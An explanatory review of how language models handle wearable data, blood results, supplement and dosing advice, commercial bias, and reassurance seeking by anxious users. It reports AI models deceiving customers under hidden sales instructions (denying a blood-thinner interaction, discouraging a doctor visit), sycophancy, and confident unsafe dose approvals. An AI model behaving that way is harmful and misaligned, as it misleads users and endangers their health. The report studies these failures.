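A language model that reads numbers as text generates its answer the same way it generates any other sentence. To average 30 nightly heart rates, it has to find the right 30 numbers in its context and generate the digits of the result. It can write out the steps, but it generates those as text too, and a mistake in one step carries into later ones. If a model got each addition right 99.5% of the time, it would complete 30 additions without error 86% of the time, and 90 additions only 64% of the time.

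The model can instead write a short program that selects the heart rate column, keeps the last 30 days and takes the average. A computer then runs the program exactly, whether it covers 30 nights or 3,000. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5.4 run Python programs, its overall score rose from 51.2% to 71.3%. Nearly all the gain came from the calculation questions, where the score rose from 45.0% to 72.9%. Showing the model charts instead of numbers lowered its overall score to 36.6% or less.

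Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024) built an early system for answering questions about wearable data, described in *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2026. The system is an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly plans, runs code or a web search, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Using Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model now several generations old, the agent correctly answered 84% of numerical questions, such as how many of the last seven days had more than 5,000 steps. The questions were about four simulated users, whose records the researchers generated from patterns in the data of 30,000 Fitbit and Pixel Watch owners.

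A chatbot that analyzes data by writing code is less likely to get the arithmetic wrong, but more likely to calculate the wrong thing. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about diet, sleep, activity and mood, using the records of 100 people. Each model read the data as text in one condition, and in the other wrote a single database query and answered from the results. Eleven of the 13 models did worse with the query. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 57% to 35% because its query retrieved the right records only 36% of the time. When it had the right records, it answered correctly 96% of the time.

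An agent can reduce such errors by planning first and correcting code that fails. Heydari and colleagues built one on Gemini 2.0. Its code passed 75.5% of experts' checks on the first attempt and 79.0% after up to five corrections, compared with 58.4% for Gemini's code without the agent. The agent also scored 67% on checking for sufficient data, up from 5%, but many of its plans could still lead to conclusions based on too few readings.

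### Computed summaries

Developers can go further and have fixed code do the calculation before the chatbot receives any data. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested such a system, which they had built at the company Sports Vision AI. When someone asks about last week's steps, a language model turns the question into a structured query without access to the data. Tested code then works out the answer. The chatbot receives a short summary, which might include the total for the recorded days and a warning that three days are missing.

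Kodathala and colleagues compared giving the chatbot summaries with giving it all the raw data. They tested nine models on 100 questions about ten simulated people, whose records contained deliberate faults such as missing days. Average accuracy was 83% with raw data and 97% with summaries. The gain shrinks from 14 points to about 7 after excluding runs in which the model hit its output limit and a trend question whose answer key matched the system's own rule. They also tried some of Merrill and colleagues' questions. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for three leading models and one older one.

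| Model | Simulated people, raw data | Simulated people, summaries | Merrill questions, raw data | Merrill questions, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96 | 100 | 65 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98 | 100 | 67 | 52 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82 | 98 | 43 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 98 | 55 | 55 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had little room to improve on the simulated people. On the Merrill questions they did much worse with summaries, mainly because the system releases as little personal data as it can. It often calculated how many days met some condition but gave the chatbot only a "yes" or "no". After the system was revised to release the counts, six downloadable models averaged 55% with either method on a new set of questions.

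Errors in the published answer key also make the Merrill scores look low. Kodathala and colleagues found that the key treats "the last seven days" as eight days and counts time in bed as sleep, so a model that followed the wording of the question could be marked wrong. They rescored the answers to correct the date error, but some of the other faults remained and affected both methods.

The same difference between weak and strong models appeared in real data from 16 people. Summaries raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 63% to 84%, but lowered that of gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model, from 90% to 82%. The revised system removed most of that loss. Computed summaries are therefore most useful for models that calculate poorly. A strong model may do better with the full record, though it then receives far more personal data than it needs to answer the question.

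### How the errors arise

**Units and reference intervals.** Meyer and colleagues found that GPT models multiplied a correct range for cyclosporine, a transplant drug, by the patient's weight of 70 kg, turning 50–200 into 3,500–14,000. Another answer gave the normal range for hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45 percent. Those numbers are correct as fractions, but the percentages should be 36 to 45. A user with a normal result of 41% would seem to be at about 90 times the upper limit.

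**Age and sex.** A hemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL is normal for most women and low for a man, so a chatbot that loses track of the user's sex can call a low result normal or a normal result low. Sleep advice also depends on age, since the usual minimum of seven hours applies to adults under 65. How often models make this mistake is unclear. Meyer and colleagues' imaginary patient was always 30, and Lee and colleagues supplied each user's age and sex with every question, which an app may not do.

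Chatbots can add correctly and still report a wrong total when the data contain duplicates or gaps. One person simulated by Kodathala and colleagues carried a phone and wore a watch, and both devices counted many of the same steps. Given the raw data, gpt-oss-120b added the two counts and reported 11,405 steps for a day on which the person had taken 7,409. When a week's record was missing days, several weaker models undercounted by reporting the sum of the remaining days as the weekly total, while GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon always answered that the total was unknown.

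**False trends.** Kodathala and colleagues asked language models whether simulated people's heart rate variability had risen, fallen or stayed flat over four weeks. Models that read the raw data were right 44% of the time. Always answering "flat" would have scored higher, because most of the people had no trend. For one person with no trend, Llama 3.3 70B compared weekly averages and reported a decline. The AskWearables code reports a trend only if the slope is at least 2.5 times its standard error, which measures how much the slope would vary by chance. In 28 nights of random readings, a slope that steep appears about 2% of the time. Even then, an app that checked 15 independent measures would find at least one false trend in about a quarter of users (1 − 0.98^15 ≈ 0.26).

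*The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* (Niu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests in which chatbots read results in isolation. Given a raised glucose with a normal HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, ChatGPT did not consider whether the patient had eaten before the test. In another study, chatbots overestimated how serious the results were in 22–33% of cases, compared with 1% for doctors. These were older models, and the 2026 textbook cases can't show whether newer ones still misread results in isolation, because each case included the history that a user might leave out.

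**Different answers to the same question.** Most chatbots choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Kodathala and colleagues asked six downloadable models 20 questions about sleep, five times each. A model gave the same answer all five times on 49% of the questions when given raw data and on 86% when given computed summaries. They did not repeat these questions with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Asking again can reveal that an answer is unstable, but a consistent answer can still be wrong, as when a model always adds the phone's steps to the watch's.

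### Advice based on real people's data

In the studies closest to a wellness customer's situation, experts judged summaries and advice that models wrote from real people's records. Heydari and colleagues' health agent used wearable data and blood tests to write summaries for 30 participants in a metabolic health study. Five clinicians rated 65% of these summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% for Gemini without the agent. They judged that 83% of the agent's summaries carried little or no risk of harm, 15% a risk of mild harm and 2% a risk of moderate to severe harm.

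*Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT Health, a commercial health model, on the Fitbit records of US adults. The model received each person's readings with basic statistics already calculated, along with summaries of sleep research. Physicians and medical students checked its advice against the records for 30 people. They rated the advice 3.80 out of 5 for overall quality and 4.08 for data accuracy, so the model still made some errors about the data even with those statistics supplied.

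A much smaller model that Tan and colleagues trained for this one task scored 4.98 for data accuracy and 4.47 overall. They also designed the format of the advice, which may have favored their model. But the result suggests that a narrow system can report someone's sleep data more accurately than a large general one. The raters assessed only the written advice, so their scores don't show whether anyone who followed it would have slept better.

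## When is a supplement recommendation justified, and what do chatbots recommend?

A blood result justifies taking a supplement only if six things are true:

1. The low value is real, so a repeat test would confirm it.
2. A value that low marks a deficiency, and doesn't merely miss a company's optimal range.
3. The supplement raises the value.
4. Raising the value improves something people care about, such as tiredness, fractures or heart attacks.
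5. The dose is safe with this person's conditions and medicines.
6. The product contains what its label lists.

If any of these fails, the recommendation is not justified. A testing company can easily appear to confirm the third, because a retest usually shows a higher value, though some of the rise is regression to the mean. Confirming the fourth often takes a trial with thousands of people, and many popular supplements have either never had such a trial or done badly in one.

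### Vitamin D

Laboratories judge vitamin D status by the blood level of 25-hydroxyvitamin D. The level falls in winter, when people get less sun, so a person who tests low in March may test higher in September without taking a supplement.

Experts disagree about which vitamin D levels count as low. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that 20 ng/mL was enough for nearly everyone. That same year the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, set a higher threshold of 30 ng/mL, which many laboratories adopted. A level of 26 was therefore adequate by the first standard but "insufficient" by the second. The Endocrine Society dropped its 30 ng/mL target in its 2024 guideline because trials had not shown which level brings a benefit. Older articles still use that target, and language models have probably learned from many of them.

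Vitamin D supplements do raise the level of vitamin D in the blood. In VITAL, the largest US trial of vitamin D, researchers gave 25,871 older adults either 2,000 international units a day or a placebo. Among participants who had a second blood test after a year, the average level in the vitamin D group had risen from about 30 to 42 ng/mL. But over a median of 5.3 years, the two groups had nearly the same number of cancers, heart attacks, strokes and fractures.

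| People who developed the condition | Vitamin D (12,927 people) | Dummy pill (12,944 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 793 | 824 |
| Heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease | 396 | 409 |
| Any fracture | 769 | 782 |
| Autoimmune disease | 123 | 155 |

Only the difference in autoimmune disease was larger than chance would easily explain. VITAL examined many outcomes, so one such result could still be a fluke.

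VITAL tested vitamin D mainly in people whose levels were already adequate, as most wellness company customers' levels would be. The researchers accepted people whatever their vitamin D level, and only about one in eight of those tested were below 20 ng/mL. The trial did not test vitamin D as a treatment for deficiency. Severe deficiency softens the bones, causing rickets in children and osteomalacia in adults, and vitamin D treats both.

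The 2024 vitamin D guideline advises healthy adults under 75 not to take more than the standard recommended intake, which is 600 IU a day up to age 70 and 800 after that. It also advises against routine testing of healthy adults. It favors supplements for children, pregnant women, people over 75 and people with prediabetes at high risk of diabetes, without a blood test first. So a chatbot that tells a healthy 45-year-old with a blood level of 26 ng/mL to take 2,000 IU a day is making an unsupported recommendation. That dose is unlikely to hurt them, since the US upper limit is 4,000 IU, but the trial evidence gives them little reason to expect a benefit.

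### Iron for confirmed iron deficiency

Iron is different because a low ferritin result has few explanations other than low iron stores. The test more often misses a deficiency than falsely indicates one, because inflammation raises ferritin and can make the result look normal in someone who is ill. Iron tablets refill the stores over several months, and in people with anemia they also raise hemoglobin, which carries oxygen.

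People treated for low iron also feel better, even some who are not anemic. In a trial published in 2012, Vaucher and colleagues studied 198 menstruating women with unexplained fatigue, normal hemoglobin and ferritin below 50 µg/L. Half took 80 mg of iron a day for 12 weeks and half took a placebo. Fatigue scores fell by 48% with iron and 29% with the placebo, a benefit of 19 percentage points from iron.

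These women are much like the tired 40-year-old with a smart ring and a blood panel. If her ferritin is low on a repeat test, a chatbot can tell her that iron has helped women like her. The same advice would be wrong for a tired man with normal ferritin, because the trial didn't include anyone like him. If his ferritin were low, he would need to find out why before treating it, because in men and in women past menopause the cause can be slow bleeding from bowel cancer.

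Iron can also be unsafe. People with hemochromatosis, an inherited condition, absorb too much iron, and taking more can damage their liver. Iron tablets reduce the absorption of levothyroxine, a common thyroid medicine, so patients usually take the two several hours apart.

### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as a blood level, used in place of an outcome people care about. Researchers use surrogates because they change within weeks, while fractures and heart attacks take years to accumulate. A surrogate is reliable if treatments that improve it also improve the real outcome. LDL cholesterol has been a reliable surrogate, since several kinds of drug that lower it also prevent heart attacks.

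Homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, is a poor guide to whether a supplement protects the heart. People with high levels have more heart disease, and B vitamins lower the level. In a 2010 analysis of eight trials with more than 37,000 participants, folic acid, often taken with other B vitamins, cut homocysteine by about 25%, but the people who took it had as many heart attacks and other major vascular events as those who didn't. High homocysteine may be a by-product of whatever damages the arteries. A customer who takes B vitamins after a high test result will probably see their level return to normal, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that their heart is now safer.

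In a 2025 analysis of about 1,000 VITAL participants, vitamin D slowed the shortening of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that wear down with age. But vitamin D had not reduced cancers, heart attacks or fractures in the full trial, and slower aging should delay all three. A company could still easily present the telomere result as evidence that vitamin D slows aging.

### What an average benefit means for one person

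Even a proven benefit can be very small for one person. Suppose a supplement cuts the risk of a heart attack by 20%, and a healthy customer has a 1% chance of having one in the next five years. The supplement lowers that chance to 0.8%. Among 500 such customers, five would have a heart attack in that time without the supplement and four with it, so taking it would prevent a heart attack for one person in 500.

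The number of people who must take a supplement for one to benefit is 1 divided by (starting risk × relative reduction). With a 1% starting risk and a 20% reduction, that is 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.2) = 500 people. With a 10% starting risk it would be 50, so the same "20% lower risk" would prevent ten times as many heart attacks in a group of the same size. If the pills cost $15 a month, the 500 low-risk customers would spend $450,000 over five years to prevent one heart attack.

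The VITAL result on autoimmune disease resembles this invented case. If the effect was real, vitamin D cut a 1.2% risk by about a fifth, so roughly 400 people would have to take it for five years to prevent one case. A chatbot that reports only "22% lower risk" is correct, but most readers will badly misunderstand the figure.

### Safe doses and honest labels

The tolerable upper intake level is the highest daily amount of a nutrient that is likely to be safe for almost everyone. According to *A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives*, experts set this limit by taking either the lowest dose known to cause harm or the highest dose at which no harm has appeared, then dividing it by an uncertainty factor that is larger when the data are weaker. They have set limits for 24 of the 37 vitamins and minerals they have reviewed, so a chatbot often has no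 official maximum to check a dose against.

Where limits exist, they can differ greatly. Too much vitamin B6 damages nerves, causing numbness and tingling. In 1998, US experts set a limit of 100 mg a day, half of a 200 mg dose that seemed harmless. In 2023, European experts set a limit of 12 mg a day, about a quarter of a 50 mg dose linked to nerve damage.

*Vitamin B6 Doses on United States Dietary Supplement Labels* (Staiger, 2026) compared the labels of 11,367 adult products with these limits. About 39% directed users to take more than the European limit, and 5.1% directed them to take at least the US limit. Over half of the products in the second group were not sold as vitamin B6 or B-complex, so a buyer might not realize they contained much of it. Someone who takes a multivitamin and a magnesium product for sleep could get B6 from both. A chatbot would need the full label of every product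 the person takes in order to notice this.

These overlaps matter because supplement use is common. *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Excessive Dietary Supplement Use Among Japanese Adults* cites data that 61% of Americans used supplements in 2021–2023 and about 10% of adult users exceeded the upper limit for iron or zinc. It also notes that too much vitamin D can raise blood calcium.

Staiger counted what labels listed, which may not match what is in the bottle. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested 25 melatonin gummy products sold in the US and found that 22 had inaccurate labels. One contained no melatonin, and the others had between 74% and 347% of the stated amount. Seals from independent testers such as the US Pharmacopeia and NSF show that someone has checked the contents, but not that the product works.

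### How chatbots answer questions about supplements

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published the best-known test of chatbots on topics like these in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots did worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance, and best on vaccines and cancer.

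The wording of the questions partly explains these high rates. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that Tiller and colleagues designed the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation or harmful advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common bad answers are. The method can reveal weaknesses, but chatbots probably give problematic answers to fewer than half of ordinary nutrition questions.

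The definition of "problematic" was also broad, covering any answer that could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The raters also looked for false balance, meaning answers that treated scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. An answer that recommended a harmless but useless pill could count as problematic, so the 49.6% is relevant to unsupported recommendations but doesn't measure how often the advice was dangerous.

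Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were responses to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, and nine were responses to closed questions, which often had one correct answer. "Which supplements should I take for energy?" is an open-ended question, and it assumes that some supplement will help.

The chatbots refused to answer only twice, both times from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. Refusing rarely isn't necessarily a fault, since an answer that corrects a false premise helps more than a refusal. The tone was more worrying, because the chatbots wrote confidently and with few caveats even when they were wrong. Half of the reference lists they supplied were no more than 40% complete.

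ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers, 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's were problematic, but overall quality did not differ significantly among the five chatbots. Tiller and colleagues tested the versions available to the public in February 2025, and the companies have since released newer models. The researchers asked general questions and supplied no lab results, so the audit can't show whether personal data makes such advice better or worse.

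Two older Japanese studies looked at supplements alone. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, asked Microsoft's Copilot in 2023 whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements worked against six conditions, such as diabetes and joint pain. Two physicians reviewed the evidence and judged only three of the 180 combinations effective. Copilot called 53 to 86 of them effective, depending on its settings, so at least 50 of those answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 32–36%.

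Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 180 questions in *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*. GPT-4 classified only 20 combinations as effective and was right 56% of the time. GPT-4o, tested a year later, classified 18 as effective and was right 59% of the time. Most of the remaining errors confused "uncertain" with "not effective", which is a less costly mistake for a buyer. However, 82.5% of the answers contained a phrase such as "may help", which gives the reader little information because it can apply to almost any supplement.

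Copilot also ran on GPT-4 in 2023, yet it did much worse than GPT-4 in ChatGPT, probably because it searched the web. Nearly 73% of its citations led to sources the researchers classed as unverified, mostly blogs and unregulated health sites, and one answer in ten cited a page that did not support the claim. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but many more now search the web, where sellers write much of the material about supplements.

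A newer test found fewer outright errors but a lot of inconsistency. In April 2026, Sun, Chu and colleagues asked five chatbots 15 questions on behalf of an imaginary 39-year-old marathon runner, repeating each question ten times (*Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They used faster models without extended reasoning, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They reported no clear violations of scientific consensus in the plans for eating before and during the race.

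The amounts varied widely, though. Sun and colleagues checked the advice on carbohydrate intake during the race against a range of 30–90 grams an hour. Gemini recommended 50 to 60, while the Chinese chatbot Doubao recommended anywhere from 5 to 145. One Doubao answer recommended at least 115 grams an hour, but its schedule of energy gels supplied at most 45.

When the runner asked about supplements before the race, Doubao mentioned iron in all ten answers, ChatGPT in four and Gemini in none. She had given no ferritin result, so there was no way to tell whether she needed it. Whether iron came up depended on the app and, with ChatGPT, on chance. The chatbots also differed in how often they advised trying a new supplement in training before using it in a race, and the least consistent did so in only five of ten answers.

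A question about diet can become a medical one without the user noticing. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. Most of the information was useful, but all five chatbots tested produced some potentially harmful content. They had difficulty recognizing when an ordinary question about food needed medical caution, as it may when the person asking is pregnant.

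### Doses and drug interactions

In the most detailed recent test of dosing advice, *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 230 questions about the painkillers acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them drawn from Reddit. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and "ambiguous" was correct when the question left out something essential, such as the time of the previous dose. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 62%, while always answering "no" would have scored 50%.

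The models approved between 14% and 60.5% of the doses that the label rules prohibited. GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of acetaminophen at once, twice a day, because the daily total stayed within 4,000 mg, but it did not apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model tested, approved only 15% of prohibited doses, but it rejected fewer than half of them and called most of the others ambiguous. Calling a prohibited dose ambiguous is safer than approving it, but it leaves the user without a clear warning.

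Supplying the dosing rules raised accuracy, but it could also make models overlook missing information. A checklist of things to verify made them more cautious but sometimes less accurate. Five of the eight models were small downloadable ones, so the worst figures don't describe leading chatbots. But many supplements lack the clear dosing rules printed on every packet of painkillers, so a chatbot that does poorly with acetaminophen is unlikely to do better with ashwagandha.

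Interactions are harder, because the chatbot has to notice a risk that the user hasn't mentioned. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested language models on 2,443 simulated consultations, each containing either a drug interaction or a contraindication (a condition that makes a drug unsafe). The models did worse when the conversation only implied the risk. Wellness customers are likely to imply risks rather than state them. For example, someone who asks about turmeric for sore knees may mention a past blood clot, but not the blood thinner they take because of it.

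*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) suggests one cause. General writing about drugs mentions their benefits about twice as often as their safety limits, but official US drug labels do not have this imbalance. Language models learn mainly from general writing and reproduce its bias. The study covered medicines and used multiple-choice questions. The imbalance may well be worse for supplements, since so much of the writing about them is marketing.

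A chatbot can give more accurate answers by drawing on a vetted source. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that looks up answers in Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's database of herbs and supplements. They tested it and nine general models on questions about 26 substances, including their interactions with cancer drugs. The chatbot was correct in 92% of cases, compared with 62% for the best general model. The general models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the questions covered only substances in the database, so the gap may be smaller with newer models and in ordinary use.

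Even professional databases differ in which herb-drug interactions they list. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* used four of them to check what patients with chronic diseases in Vietnam were taking. Of 320 people who used herbal medicines, 31% had at least one potential interaction, but one database flagged 51 different combinations and another only 12 among the same patients. Most of the flagged interactions were moderate or minor, and the study did not establish how many would cause harm. A chatbot's answer of "no known interactions" therefore depends partly on which sources it used, and for little-studied herbs it may reflect only a lack of research.

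### Who profits from the recommendation

Some companies sell both blood tests and supplements. Topol described several in early 2025. Lifeforce charged $349 for a first set of 48 biomarkers and $149 a month afterwards, and gave members a discount on the supplements it sold them based on their results. Parsley Health also combined advanced testing with supplement discounts. Thorne and Life Extension sold supplements that partly matched their test panels.

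Such a company earns more when more customers seem to be deficient, and it usually sets the optimal range that determines who counts as deficient. This doesn't prove that any recommendation is wrong, and a customer with a real deficiency may be glad to get treatment in the same place. Topol notes that many of these companies also provide support from clinicians. The companies could answer part of the criticism by publishing how often they advise customers to buy nothing.

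A seller can also give its chatbot instructions that customers never see. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight language models as sales assistants in simulated conversations, including some about supplements that could interact with medicines. The instructions ranged from neutral to extreme, and the extreme version told the model to close the sale and leave out caveats that might discourage a purchase. A language model judged the conversations and counted a severe failure when the assistant actively harmed or deceived the customer.

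Under the extreme instructions, Grok 4.1 failed severely in 54% of healthcare cases, Mistral Large in 40% and Gemini 3 Pro in 24%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no severe failures in healthcare. When a customer on blood thinners asked whether a supplement was safe, Grok 4.1 said the supplement had no known interactions and discouraged the customer from asking a doctor. Even under mild instructions, which told it only to highlight premium products when appropriate, Grok 4.1 coached an influencer to promote a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin.

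The healthcare figures come from only seven basic scenarios, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the model with the best results. Petrova and Burden compared the scores it gave with human ratings and found close agreement and negligible favoritism. They did not study real shops, so the number of supplement sellers that give their chatbots such instructions remains unknown. The zero rates do show that developers can train a model to resist these instructions.

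Brand names also appear in answers from general chatbots. In the marathon study, Gemini recommended gels by Maurten, GU and SIS. Kamal Patel, co-founder of the supplement information company Examine, describes in its article *AI is tricking people into buying supplements* (2026) how he asked an AI tool for an easier way to make ginger tea and got unrequested suggestions for brands of ginger and fiber supplements. When he questioned the tool, it "confessed" why it had suggested them, but a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is not evidence that anyone paid for the mention. A brand may appear simply because websites mention it often, and the user can't tell which explanation is right.

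Outside researchers also have trouble detecting commercial bias in supplement advice. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,536 answers to product questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. They concluded that researchers can't assume that a single answer, or answers collected through the developer interface, represent what consumers see. An auditor looking for this bias would have to use the consumer apps and ask each question many times.

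OpenAI and Anthropic have responded differently to the concern about advertising. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that they would be separate from the answers and would not influence them. It also said that it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health and mental health during the test. Anthropic announced in February that Claude would carry no ads or paid product placements. It gave the example of a user with trouble sleeping, and said that an assistant funded by advertising would have a reason to try to sell that user something as well as look for the cause.

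OpenAI's rule depends on recognizing which conversations are about health. People often raise health matters during other conversations, and a request for the best magnesium brand looks much like any other shopping question. The rule also covers only paid advertisements. A chatbot trained on marketing copy can recommend a useless supplement even if no one paid for the recommendation.

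## What happens when a worried user asks a chatbot for reassurance?

A flagged blood result or an odd smartwatch reading can worry a healthy person, and the easiest place to ask whether they are ill is the chatbot that explained it. One clear answer is enough for most people, but for someone with health anxiety, the relief often wears off quickly and they ask again.

Health anxiety is persistent worry about illness that comes from misreading bodily sensations and causes distress or disrupts daily life. Suppose a man notices his eyelid twitching and fears a fatal nerve disease. He asks a chatbot, which tells him that twitches are nearly always harmless, and his fear subsides. That relief makes him more likely to ask again the next time he is afraid. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement because the habit grows stronger by removing something unpleasant.

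Asking also prevents the man from learning that he didn't need to ask. *A Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Chatbot (Otis) for Health Anxiety Management* explains that reassurance seeking and avoidance both maintain anxiety, because the person never discovers that they could have coped with the fear. If he had waited, his fear would probably have faded and he would still have been healthy. Instead, he credits the chatbot's answer for his relief, and the next twitch frightens him just as much.

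Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves a similar cycle. People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and perform repeated acts (compulsions) to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. In exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment, patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains that patients learn from the gap between the disaster they expected and what happens. An answer that ends the uncertainty too early can remove that gap.

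It is reasonable for someone who finds a new lump to ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor. They need information, and the answer may change what they do. If a doctor has examined the lump and the person asks about it ten more times that week, the answers mainly serve to calm them. The first and tenth questions may be worded identically, so a chatbot can tell them apart only if it has the earlier conversations.

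Reassurance seeking also differs from asking for support, such as help in coping with a fear. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* compared patients with the two conditions. Both groups described reassurance seeking as time-consuming and hard to resist, but far fewer patients with health anxiety than with OCD said they sought support. A chatbot that answers only the medical question may therefore give patients with health anxiety more of the reassurance they already seek too often.

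Health anxiety is treatable. *Effectiveness and prediction of treatment adherence to guided internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* followed 447 patients through a 12-week online course, after which 44% were in remission. The study had no untreated comparison group, so some patients might have improved anyway, but such courses had also worked in earlier randomized trials.

### Evidence from online searching

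Long before chatbots became common, researchers studied this cycle in people who searched the web for health information. They call it cyberchondria when the repeated searching increases a person's distress and the person continues despite the harm. According to *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*, studies taken together show a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. This association is strong, but it could arise because searching makes people anxious, because anxious people search more, or both.

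Surveys show that many people feel worse when they search for health information online. *eHealth literacy in emergency care*, a review, describes one study in which 39.9% of participants became anxious or worried while searching and another in which about 70% often or always felt anxious afterwards. The effect seems to depend on how anxious people are about their health. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. An average across all users could therefore hide the harm to the anxious group.

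The information people find also matters. In another study from the review, participants who did not search were significantly less anxious, as were those whose version of Google directed them to physician-approved information.

There is limited evidence that searching less reduces anxiety. *Googling and health anxiety in older age* describes one patient in therapy whose symptom searches and health anxiety both declined. Her searching declined two or three sessions before her anxiety did, which weakly suggests that the searching was helping to maintain it. But she was receiving several kinds of help at once, so the therapy may have reduced both.

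### Evidence from chatbot use

The most direct study of chatbots and reassurance is small. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analyzed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD, and 31 of them described compulsions that involved AI. These included asking a chatbot for reassurance, confessing to it and having it make decisions. One poster now sent their worries to ChatGPT instead of to friends, and wrote that the friends probably thought the poster had recovered. Another found ChatGPT harder to give up than Google because it would address the exact details of a fear.

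Not all the posts were negative. One person said that reassurance from AI always ended a spiral of obsessive thoughts, and another reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions. Barkhuff, who has personal experience of OCD, chose posts by keyword and classified them alone. People who are struggling may also be more likely to post. The study shows that people use chatbots this way, but it can't show how many do or whether their symptoms get worse.

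By contrast, the 24 adults with OCD interviewed in 2024 for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) valued reassurance from clinicians and felt that AI could not replicate it. The interviews were mostly about technology in health care, so participants may not have mentioned private habits such as asking ChatGPT about a feared illness.

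*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) describes a British Psychological Society survey of 197 practitioners. They reported a 49% rise over a year in clients' use of AI, across every kind of mental health problem. Seven in ten were concerned about clients turning to AI for mental health support.

An article from *The Atlantic*, reposted by HEAL Security, describes a man named Mallon who kept asking ChatGPT about his health after a cancer scare. The conversations prompted him to see several specialists and have MRI scans of his head, neck and spine. He blamed both the scare and the chatbot for his anxiety, but only the chatbot for prolonging it after the additional tests found nothing wrong. He eventually stopped the conversations with help from a mental health coach and medication. One case can't show whether he would have used a search engine the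 same way.

*Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that there is not yet direct evidence that chatbots cause cyberchondria. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user with OCD repeatedly asks the chatbot to promise that a feared outcome will not happen. The audit checks whether the chatbot keeps giving reassurance or gently limits it and encourages the user to tolerate some uncertainty. This kind of audit can compare products, but measuring how the answers affect users' anxiety requires a study of real users.

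### Why chatbots could make the cycle worse

Relatives and friends eventually get tired of answering the same question. They hesitate, admit they don't know or refuse to answer, and a therapist can ask them to stop giving reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues argue that this friction helps patients by leaving them some time with their uncertainty. A chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, and the user can rephrase a question until the answer matches the fear exactly.

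Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, could add to the problem. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Zaboski and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four tasks and concluded that this training was the likely cause.

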